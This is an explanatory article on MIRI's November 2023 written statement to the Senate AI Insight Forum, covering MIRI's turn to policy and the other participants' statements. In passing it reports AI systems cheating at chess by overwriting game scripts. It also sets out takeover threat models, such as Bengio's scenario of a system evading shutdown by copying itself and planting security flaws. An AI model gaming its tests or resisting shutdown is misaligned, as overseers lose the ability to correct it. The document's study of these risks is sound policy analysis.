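# Malo Bourgon's 2023 statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum and MIRI's turn to policy

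## MIRI's move away from research, 2020 to October 2023

In a written statement dated 29 November 2023, Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told US senators that smarter-than-human AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it before learning how to control its goals. He proposed an international coalition that would hold off building it until scientists agreed it was safe. The statement was for the AI Insight Forum, nine closed-door meetings on AI that Chuck Schumer and three other senators held with outside experts that autumn. Until that year, MIRI had spent most of its time on research and had aimed most of its outreach at people who might do such research.

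MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users want it to pursue. MIRI worried that a system maximising a stated goal would push anything the goal leaves out to whatever extreme helps, even if people care a great deal about it. Its researchers hoped to work out, before anyone built a system more capable than its makers, how to give it goals that match human intentions and how to keep it correctable if they got the goals wrong.

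Bourgon came from the administrative side of MIRI. According to *Malo Bourgon*, his biography on MIRI's website, he joined in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph, and worked as a program management analyst before becoming chief operating officer. By the time of MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he had taken over staff management from Nate Soares, then the executive director, so that Soares could spend more time on research.

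MIRI had changed direction several times before 2023. Bourgon gives the dates in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with risks to human survival. In 2013 it took up "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of what a reasoning, goal-directed system is, and in 2017 it moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme.

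### Advice to the White House in 2016

MIRI had made a submission to the US government before its 2023 statement. In the summer of 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on the future of AI. MIRI, which had just attended the office's workshop on safety and control, according to a newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute (2016), sent a response. The White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports 161 responses.

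Most of what MIRI sent was a research agenda with three parts: specifying goals that capture what the operators intend, making systems reliably pursue the goals they have, and making systems tolerate design errors (for instance, by giving a system no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown). On policy, MIRI worried that engineers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, so it wanted governments to encourage developers to cooperate, perhaps through multinational projects. But it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts disagreed so widely about AI's future and because AI research could do so much good in the near term.

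Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, replied separately. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints an extract in which Critch argued that machine learning researchers lacked the habit, common in computer security, of searching hard for ways their own systems could fail. The White House report that followed cited a MIRI paper on the track record of AI predictions, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

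In 2023, Bourgon's advice on regulation was nearly the opposite of this, though the fear of races and the wish for international cooperation were already present in 2016.

### The failure of the 2017 research

In 2017, MIRI began a research programme to find an alternative to modern machine learning. Developers train today's systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve, and nobody designs or fully understands the result. MIRI wanted a foundation on which people could build a capable system and see how its thinking worked. It kept most of this research secret by default.

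In December 2020 Soares gave up the project. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a post by Bourgon, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress. Soares thought alignment had to be solved before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and on that view even a sound project is worth abandoning if it moves too slowly. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work or went on to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the situation more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles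 of attack".

Critics later overstated this admission. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) says MIRI admitted that its efforts "utterly failed", as part of an argument that theoretical work on AI safety had achieved little. Soares was writing about only one programme, though it was the largest, and some of those involved still had hope in the theory behind it. The agent foundations team stayed the same size afterwards. However, MIRI had no better idea to replace the programme with, and its leaders were just as pessimistic about nearly everything other alignment researchers were trying.

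The options MIRI listed in December 2020 all involved research rather than policy. It could house a wider range of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry the old insights forward in another form.

Over the next two years, according to MIRI, the staff looked for more promising plans, continued the older research on a smaller scale, argued with other people in the field and wrote up their views, which were bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 of seeing no way out "through hard work alone", and did not expect governments to provide one either. In a September 2021 discussion, quoted by a reader in a comment thread where Yudkowsky also took part, Yudkowsky said that given any plausible level of international coordination, "we have a technical problem". Yudkowsky suggested that people who thought policy could succeed where alignment research had not should practise on something easier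 first, such as a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous). Challenged much later about the apparent change of mind, Yudkowsky denied having become an optimist about policy, saying "There is just nothing else left."

### What changed in 2023

MIRI's public position changed shortly before its strategy did. Answering questions in October 2023, one staff member recalled that MIRI had joined calls to stop AGI development by late December 2022, but mostly on principle and for lack of better ideas. MIRI did not have any real hope in policy until later.

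In his account for MIRI, Bourgon gives several reasons for the move away from research. One is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were better than some at MIRI had expected. This made it more plausible to them that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no further advances in method. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median guess was that AGI was nine years away.

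In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long and despairing interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article for TIME that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI was used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, but people outside it were more receptive. When they heard that AI might kill everyone, they tended to reply that perhaps nobody should build it.

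Prominent people then began to agree publicly, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May that both had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta did. The statement proposed no particular policy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It benefited MIRI by helping to make extinction from AI a respectable subject.

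MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might act. The change of strategy needed both shifts. MIRI still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed.

### The TIME article

Yudkowsky's article, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, went much further than anything Bourgon later told the Senate. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He believed that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years.

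The article's demands were these:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries
- the shutdown of all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, moving down over the years as training methods become more efficient
- immediate multinational agreements, so that the banned work does not simply move abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold
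- readiness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement builds one
- a diplomatic position that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, with allied nuclear powers willing to run some risk of such an exchange

Yudkowsky toyed with one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, and offered to drop it at once if it complicated matters.

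The next day a reporter raised the article at the White House. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter when the reporter read out the line about everyone on Earth and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that it "does not sound good". She laughed too, then referred to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and several times to a "comprehensive process".

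The last two demands drew the most hostile coverage. Vice headlined its piece *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and pointed out that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other's data centre would start a war. The headline is crude, but Yudkowsky's article does rank the two dangers in that order. Some readers took Yudkowsky to be proposing nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. He rejected that reading in a note dated 31 March, which now accompanies the article. He wrote that the strike would be conventional and aimed at a data centre that might kill everyone, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. He conceded that attacking a country over a treaty it never signed would be extraordinary, but offered Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

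Gretta Duleba, whom MIRI hired later that year to run its communications, had helped edit the draft. When asked about the airstrike sentence in October, she said nobody involved had foreseen how readers would take it, or they would have worked harder to make the meaning clear. "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake," she wrote of the wording, but she did not withdraw the policy.

### New leadership, and doubts about policy work

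MIRI made the change official in October 2023 in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. It had shifted its focus to "broad public communication", and technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Bourgon had replaced Soares as head of MIRI, on trial from February and formally from June. Soares became president. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, and MIRI said this acknowledged how much weight his views already carried.

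Soares wrote that the handover largely formalised the existing arrangement, since Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for years. But he also wrote that morale had been low, that few hopeful paths had been visible, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. In the discussion underneath, Bourgon said more frankly that he thought it had been rough for an organisation to have both its founder and its chief executive so openly in despair.

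MIRI continued to do research. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky could not agree on which technical directions were promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget, and MIRI hired a research manager as well as Duleba. Nor was MIRI short of money, since large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had left it with reserves of about $20 million. But it did become less guarded about discussing how powerful AI could become. For a long time the prevailing view at MIRI had been that such talk would only encourage people to build AI faster. By 2023 many of the staff thought it was too late for silence to help.

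The announcement put communication with the general public first. A reader asked whether MIRI also planned to deal with policymakers directly, and suggested starting a policy division while Congress was unusually keen to learn about AI. Duleba thought a division unlikely, but wrote that Bourgon and Yudkowsky each spent some of their time on policy and that MIRI gave technical advice to allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. Bourgon added that he and a couple of colleagues had been comparing strategies with such groups and talking to people MIRI already knew in government. He was interested in exploring engagement with policymakers, but was much less sure that it should become "an important focus of ours", because it was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". His statement to the senators followed within two months.

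Duleba's own reason was legal. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much such charities may lobby, or try to influence legislation. By default, the IRS considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, counting staff and volunteer time as well as money, and a charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. Most charities can choose a fixed scale instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, this scale allows 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, then a declining percentage of further spending, up to a maximum of $1 million a year.

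MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020. If all of that counted toward the calculation, the tax rules would have let it spend roughly $520,000 a year on lobbying, enough to employ a few people in Washington but not to make legislation its main business. The rules therefore explain why MIRI left full-time advocacy to its allies. They would not have stopped it from hiring a small policy staff in 2023, and Bourgon's doubt about expertise better explains why it had not yet done so.

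## What the statement argued and what it asked for

The forum limited written statements to five pages. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) made three claims. The first was that developers would probably soon be able to build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. The second was that if they did so with anything like their present understanding, people would lose control, meaning they could no longer correct, restrain or shut down systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The third was that the United States could act immediately to reduce the danger sharply.

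Bourgon had help with the drafting. A note on MIRI's web version thanks "many MIRI staff" and some unnamed outside advisers, and singles out Rob Bensinger, Alex Vermeer, Gretta Duleba, Matt Fallshaw and Blake Borgeson. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Bensinger and Duleba under communications and Vermeer as chief operating officer. The note does not name Soares or Yudkowsky, but its list may not be complete.

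Bourgon introduced MIRI to the senators as a "research nonprofit" that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In October MIRI had announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. He mentioned neither this change nor the failure of MIRI's largest research programme. MIRI was still paying for research, so the description was not false, but it made the statement look more like a technical assessment than it was. In a May 2024 letter to Senator Mitt Romney's office, MIRI left out the word "technical" and wrote of "research and analysis" on the challenges humanity would face.

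### How soon, and how far beyond people

Bourgon wrote that until recently, each AI system could do only one kind of task. Language models such as ChatGPT could now translate, program and pass standardised tests, and they were far better than the best systems of a year or two before. He thought truly intelligent machines could make the world radically richer if people managed to align them. He also mentioned that image generators were threatening his wife's graphic design business.

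Bourgon gave no date for human-level AI and admitted that such forecasts are hard to make. He wrote that "a growing number" of researchers thought it increasingly likely within a decade and possible within a few years. In the heading above this passage, he made the stronger claim that such systems were likely to arrive "soon."

A survey from the same autumn supports the weaker version. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, the latter date 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Forecasts had moved closer to Bourgon's view, but the typical researcher still expected to wait much longer than a decade.

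These figures are uncertain. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. Only 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part. The survey team was also not wholly separate from MIRI, whose staff page lists Grace for her work at AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey. Harlan Stewart, a co-author of the survey, had joined MIRI's communications team by April 2024.

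Bourgon next argued by analogy that AI would keep improving after it matched people. Once scientists automate a mental task such as chess, machines soon overtake people at it and stay ahead. He expected the same to happen with science, engineering, persuasion and "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world".

Chess is a convenient example because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can play itself millions of times at little cost. An experiment in biology takes as long as the cells take to grow, and nobody can replay an election to improve a political strategy. These differences are a good reason to doubt that AI would pass people as quickly at such tasks, but not to think it would stop at their level, since that would require a limit exactly at human ability. The survey respondents held a similar view. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that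 AI would be vastly better than people within two years of matching them, and 60 per cent within thirty.

### Why people would lose control

Bourgon wrote that aligning an AI system requires at least a deep understanding of how it works, and that nobody has that understanding. He said developers "grow" AI more than they build it, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had told *60 Minutes* that people designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution".

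This is the best-supported part of the argument. Only 20 per cent of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to find out an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

Bourgon's argument faces the objection that people can often control things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. AI companies could likewise test their systems and fix whatever goes wrong. Yudkowsky had answered this objection in TIME, arguing that with a system much smarter than its makers, the first serious failure may kill everyone who could have learned from it. Bourgon's argument needs this reply, but he left it out.

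To explain the danger, Bourgon again quoted Hinton, who said there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He added that humans have caused a mass extinction over the past 10,000 years because other species' interests conflicted with human goals, without any hostility toward those species.

The Hinton quotation is incomplete. It comes from The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The reporter had asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling his parents, and acknowledged that "it can happen with a baby and a mother" because of biological hardwiring. He then made the remark about the track record. He also said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

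Ten years later Hinton based a proposal on the exception. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton told a conference developers should give AI "maternal instincts", since mothers and babies are the only model we have of a less intelligent being in control. According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how to do this technically. Bourgon should have kept the exception in, and it would have done his argument little harm. The baby is safe because evolution made its mother care about it. Getting a machine to care about people that way is the alignment problem, which Bourgon believed nobody was close to solving.

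The comparison with other species is weak for a different reason. Humans took land and food from other animals because they need to eat and stay alive, and an AI system has no such needs. Hinton's answer, as reported by MIT Sloan, is that sooner or later someone will let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that gaining more control is a useful subgoal whatever the final goal. This is plausible, but in 2023 the field was not convinced. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some advanced systems might have in 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

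A March 2025 study that Rogelberg mentions gave some experimental evidence for part of what Bourgon had feared. AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts or consulting another chess program. They were pursuing a goal by means that nobody wanted, but they were not gathering power for later use.

### From loss of control to extinction

Bourgon then moved quickly from loss of control to extinction. He wrote that, in MIRI's assessment, alignment was "a surprisingly difficult technical problem that humanity is nowhere near solving". He thought it could be solved in principle, perhaps after several generations of research. But he believed time was short, and that human extinction was "the most likely outcome" if smarter-than-human AI was built before alignment was solved.

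The weakest step in Bourgon's argument is the one from loss of control to extinction, because he did not explain how the extinction would come about. Yudkowsky had sketched an explanation in TIME, writing that an AI that did not care about people would use their atoms for something else, and could begin by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Without such an explanation, a reader could accept that people would lose control and still expect them to survive, as many wild species survive alongside humans.

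MIRI was pessimistic about alignment partly because of its own experience. But it had worked mainly on mathematical theory and on an alternative to modern machine learning, so its failure may be stronger evidence against those approaches than against the prospects of alignment. Others also thought the problem was hard. In the survey, 57 per cent of respondents rated alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

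Few researchers thought extinction as likely as Bourgon did. Grace and colleagues asked them in several ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answers were 5 or 10 per cent. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Even Hinton, the only scientist Bourgon quoted, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent in June 2025.

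These numbers do not directly contradict Bourgon, because he was estimating what would happen if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, whereas the survey asked about the future as a whole. A researcher who expects someone to solve alignment in time can agree with Bourgon's claim and still put the overall risk at 5 per cent. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether anyone will solve alignment in time, and on this Bourgon gave the senators little more than MIRI's opinion.

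Two other contributors to the same forum rejected arguments of this type. The venture capitalist Martin Casado complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data". Hodan Omaar, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that with each technological breakthrough, someone claims humanity has acquired a power beyond its control.

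Casado's complaint applies to the statement, which contains no data on extinction. Nobody could supply such data for an unprecedented event, but Bourgon could have offered more evidence for the steps leading up to it. Omaar's point is a reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't settle the matter, because none of the earlier technologies was expected to outthink its makers.

"Present-day AI systems do not pose an existential threat," Bourgon wrote. But he saw a significant chance that systems in the near future would pose one, once they could carry out complex, multi-step tasks without a human involved.

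### What Congress could do at once, and the end state

In his introduction on MIRI's website, Bourgon distinguished what he expected the world would ultimately need from a few policies that could serve as "important stepping stones". The statement mixes the two across three groups of proposals, but the table separates them.

| | What Congress could do at once | End state |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic regulation** | Require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute. Empower the institute to stop development of a system if the results reveal a national security emergency. Clarify which companies are liable for damage, and make rigorous testing part of their duty of care. Fund research on testing, or set up outside auditing. | A new federal office monitors AI risks and licenses frontier development, with powers that match the risk. |
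| **Global coalition** | Study whether to require or reward keeping powerful chips in large data centres where governments can enforce rules. Fund research on how to verify whether a cluster of chips is developing AI. | Members neither build smarter-than-human AI nor let anyone else build it until scientists agree that it is safe. Export controls stop other countries from importing advanced chips or building the capacity to make them. |
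| **Computing hardware** | Create a registry of advanced chips, with their location, owner, use and cluster size. Give the Department of Commerce more money to enforce existing export controls. Direct the executive to explore an international alliance on hardware. | All frontier AI hardware sits in a limited number of large clusters under one monitoring regime. The same rules apply to every member, with no exception for governments or militaries. |

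Most of the immediate steps are modest. A senator who thought the extinction argument absurd might still want to track advanced chips or stop people from smuggling them. The large exception is the power to stop a company's project, which Bourgon wanted to give to an institute the government had only just announced.

The copy Bourgon gave the Senate, *Written statement* (2023), has two footnotes that MIRI's web version lacks. One concerns President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report the results of their safety evaluations but left unclear whether they had to run any. Bourgon pointed out that a duty only to report would discourage companies from testing. He also distrusted voluntary promises such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, arguing that soaring valuations gave AI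 companies an almost irresistible reason to carry on even when their systems posed severe risks.

The plan depends on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Bourgon called computing power the main hard-to-obtain ingredient behind the rapid growth of general AI. This is debatable as history, because the survey's respondents thought that computing, data, funding, algorithms and researchers had all contributed substantially to a decade of progress. His point is stronger when applied to enforcement, since inspectors can count chips but not ideas. However, better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a regime that watches only large clusters will miss more over time. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on computing power would have allowed for this, but the statement contains no ceiling.

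### How the demand differs from the TIME article's

Bourgon's five-page statement did not ask for an immediate stop to frontier AI development. The coalition's members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI, which did not yet exist. Companies could keep developing frontier systems below that level, under licence if Congress created the new office. The word "pause" occurs once, where Bourgon argues that international coordination would let allied countries "regulate or pause AI" without driving the work to foreign competitors.

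Bourgon set two conditions for going ahead. The first was a broad scientific consensus that people fully understood the relevant phenomena and that it was safe to proceed. The second was that developers could keep the systems away from malicious or careless people. According to the Senate copy's other footnote, company executives had admitted they could not yet protect their systems from determined states.

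Eight months earlier, Yudkowsky had called in TIME for an indefinite moratorium that would take effect at once and shut down the large clusters. Bourgon's plan would keep them open under monitoring. Both men wanted governments to track chips, and neither would exempt governments or militaries. They differed most over countries that stayed outside the agreement. Yudkowsky supported bombing their data centres as a last resort. Bourgon proposed export controls, which he expected to make training such systems "essentially impossible" for those countries, and did not discuss what to do if one of them trained such a system anyway.

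In practice the two plans might differ less than they appear to. Yudkowsky had warned that a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing, and Bourgon offered no test for telling a frontier system from one that is smarter than people. A cautious coalition would therefore have to halt some frontier training well before it reached systems smarter than people. Bourgon also did not say which scientists, or how many, had to agree before the ban could be lifted. In the survey, 35 per cent of researchers favoured slower AI progress over the next five years and 38 per cent favoured faster, so a consensus could take a long time. MIRI conceded in January 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed.

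Still, Yudkowsky's plan would stop large training runs at the outset and keep them stopped, while Bourgon's would let them continue until a regulator found reason to stop one.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) called the statement "the best current write-up of MIRI's policy recommendations". But MIRI's strategy document of that January had already reworded the aim, from not building smarter-than-human AI to halting *progress toward* it. If governments would not accept a moratorium, the document's fallback was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down AI development later. Bourgon's hardware alliance had much the same purpose, to "retain the option of refusing dangerous AI pathways". At the end of May, six months after Bourgon's statement, MIRI (2024) announced that its objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.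 Summarising the statement as a call to halt frontier AI attributes this later objective to it.

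## How the forum, the press and Congress responded

The eighth AI Insight Forum met on the morning of 6 December 2023 in the Kennedy Caucus Room of a Senate office building. The senators kept reporters out and released no transcript, so accounts of the discussion depend on what participants said afterwards. Miller (2023) collected the fullest set of these accounts in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* for the news site Tech Policy Press.

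Seventeen people took part, including Bourgon, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and people from universities, think tanks and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the forum.

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions. He wanted the group to consider, without causing panic, what guardrails, "if any", would prevent long-term harm. He also asked whether other countries would slow AGI development if the United States did, which was the problem Bourgon's coalition was meant to solve.

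### The p(doom) question

Schumer began by asking each of the seventeen participants to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe for humanity, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, one participant found this "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer would not tell Axios his own number.

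Bourgon put the odds somewhere in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't think about the figure much and saw little use in pinning it down. He considered the odds unacceptably high whether they were 50, 25 or about 17 per cent (a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette). His written statement sounds stronger because in it he was predicting only what would happen if developers went ahead too soon.

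Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He said doom was "a decision problem", because people were choosing what would happen rather than just forecasting it like the weather. He also told Miller that several participants had put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter.

Miller doesn't list who answered what, so Russell is the only source for this pattern. The written statements only partly fit it. Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, and Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both dismissed the danger. But Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, took it seriously, although he had co-founded Anthropic and had as much money at stake as anyone. Ng made the opposite accusation in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, writing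 that nonprofits have a financial incentive to "create phantoms" so that they can raise money to fight them. MIRI is a nonprofit funded by donations. Neither accusation helps settle whether the danger is real.

Okezue Bell, president of Fidutam, told Miller that one of the most contentious subjects was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Some participants thought that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters later. Participants also discussed whether companies were spreading alarm to bring in regulation that would keep out competitors, but quickly rejected the theory, according to people who were there. Russell complained that many participants denied the risk while nobody claimed to know how to control AGI. Bourgon argued that people needed to understand these machines much better to avoid losing control of them. By his own account,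 he also told the forum that general AI was different from earlier technologies and that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for it.

### How the other participants' statements compare

The U.S. Senate released statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants and lists them in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The participants prepared them for the meeting, not in reply to Bourgon, but the statements show how much of his view others shared.

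Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, came closest to sharing Bourgon's concerns. He agreed that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, and that losing control could endanger all of humanity. He called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", a much weaker claim than calling it the most likely outcome. He also explained better than Bourgon how humans might lose control. A system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself around the world, plant security flaws in important networks and win people's trust. Organisations could also gradually hand over their decisions to AI because it was faster and cheaper and their competitors were doing the same.

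Bengio wanted stricter near-term regulation than Bourgon did. He thought developers should have to prove that a potentially catastrophic system was safe before fully training and deploying it, as drug companies must for new drugs. Bourgon's interim plan relied on the AI Safety Institute to spot an emergency in the companies' test results, but Bengio warned against leaving the government to uncover the problem. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) also put the burden on developers, and proposed immediately removing from the market any system that crossed "red lines" such as self-replication or breaking into other computers.

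Bourgon went further than either of them because he eventually wanted the international coalition. Bengio wanted governments to fund several nonprofit frontier laboratories in different democracies, so that if one AGI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. Bourgon's coalition would forbid those laboratories from building anything smarter than people until scientists agreed that it was safe.

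Bourgon wanted people to understand the safety problem before they built very capable models. Kaplan disagreed, writing that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers had to work with very capable models to study them. If so, a coalition that halted development too early would deprive scientists of the evidence they needed to lift the ban. But if Bourgon was right, this research could itself produce the kind of system people feared. Kaplan acknowledged the danger and offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to manage it, since the policy would make the company pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Bourgon had told the senators not to rely on such voluntary promises.

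Ng saw no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. As an illustration, he estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying three probabilities:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

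The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The arithmetic is correct, but Bourgon's argument conflicts with the inputs. Ng based the first number partly on how well current systems avoid accidental harm, which may not predict how systems much smarter than their makers would behave. For the second, he assumed that the other leading systems would be on humanity's side, but they might have the same fault if developers had trained them by the same methods. Still, Ng set out his steps so that readers could dispute each one, which Bourgon had not done for the step from loss of control to extinction.

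Omaar, the think-tank analyst who thought such alarms accompany every new technology, compared the fear of AGI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weak, because physicists had evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years. There is no comparable evidence about machines smarter than people. Still, Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a response in case anyone built it. Bourgon's coalition would need such tests, and he had offered none. However, Omaar's institute would raise the alarm once AGI existed, which on Bourgon's view might be too late.

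Haven (2023), who ran the research institute Data & Society, objected in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* that nobody can prove or disprove a prediction of doomsday. By contrast, she pointed out, people who tried to prevent nuclear war had known what the weapons did. She wanted Congress to start with harms AI was already causing, such as biased medical treatment and civil rights abuses in policing. Her remedies still overlapped with Bourgon's. She wanted the law to require rigorous testing and reporting, and a senator could vote for mandatory testing out of concern about either current harms or extinction. She also thought the option of not using an unsafe system should appeal to people worried about extinction.

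Haven was also suspicious of alignment as a goal, since a system that does exactly what its developer intends can still do harm if those intentions are bad. Bourgon wanted to keep powerful systems away from malicious and careless people, but he wrote of making AI "want what we want" without discussing who would decide what we want.

Of the proposed remedies, the investors objected most to licensing. Ng thought that regulating AI models by size made as much sense as regulating electric motors by horsepower, and that the government should regulate particular uses, such as medical devices. He and Casado both expected large companies to use licensing to shut out smaller ones. This is a reasonable worry, and Bourgon did not address it. Casado also claimed that the industry had recently solved the "blackbox" problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Bourgon was clearly right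 that it remained unsolved. Kaplan, whose company was working on it, called it "a very difficult problem", and Russell wrote that the internal workings of these models were largely impossible to understand.

### Press coverage

Journalists covered the meeting but paid almost no attention to Bourgon's text. Axios did not name him. Miller quoted him on p(doom) and on the need to understand AI systems, but did not describe the coalition or the chip registry. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports him saying that even present-day AI raised problems people needed to address, and mentions misinformation in the 2024 elections as well as superintelligence. It does not report that he expected extinction if developers went ahead too soon, or that he wanted an international agreement to stop them.

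Reporters also heard a less alarming account than Bourgon had given. Schumer told them that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Todd Young, another host, said there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a method for measuring them.

Politico's technology podcast covered Bourgon's views at greater length, in an interview with its host, Steven Overly, about the restrictions he wanted. This is probably the episode on existential risk that Politico released on 12 December 2023. Its title, "Humans are not some peak of cognitive ability", closely resembles a line in the statement. The blurb describes Bourgon as someone who fears what AI could do "if it falls into the wrong hands". He did fear that, but his main argument was that smarter-than-human AI would escape control no matter who built it.

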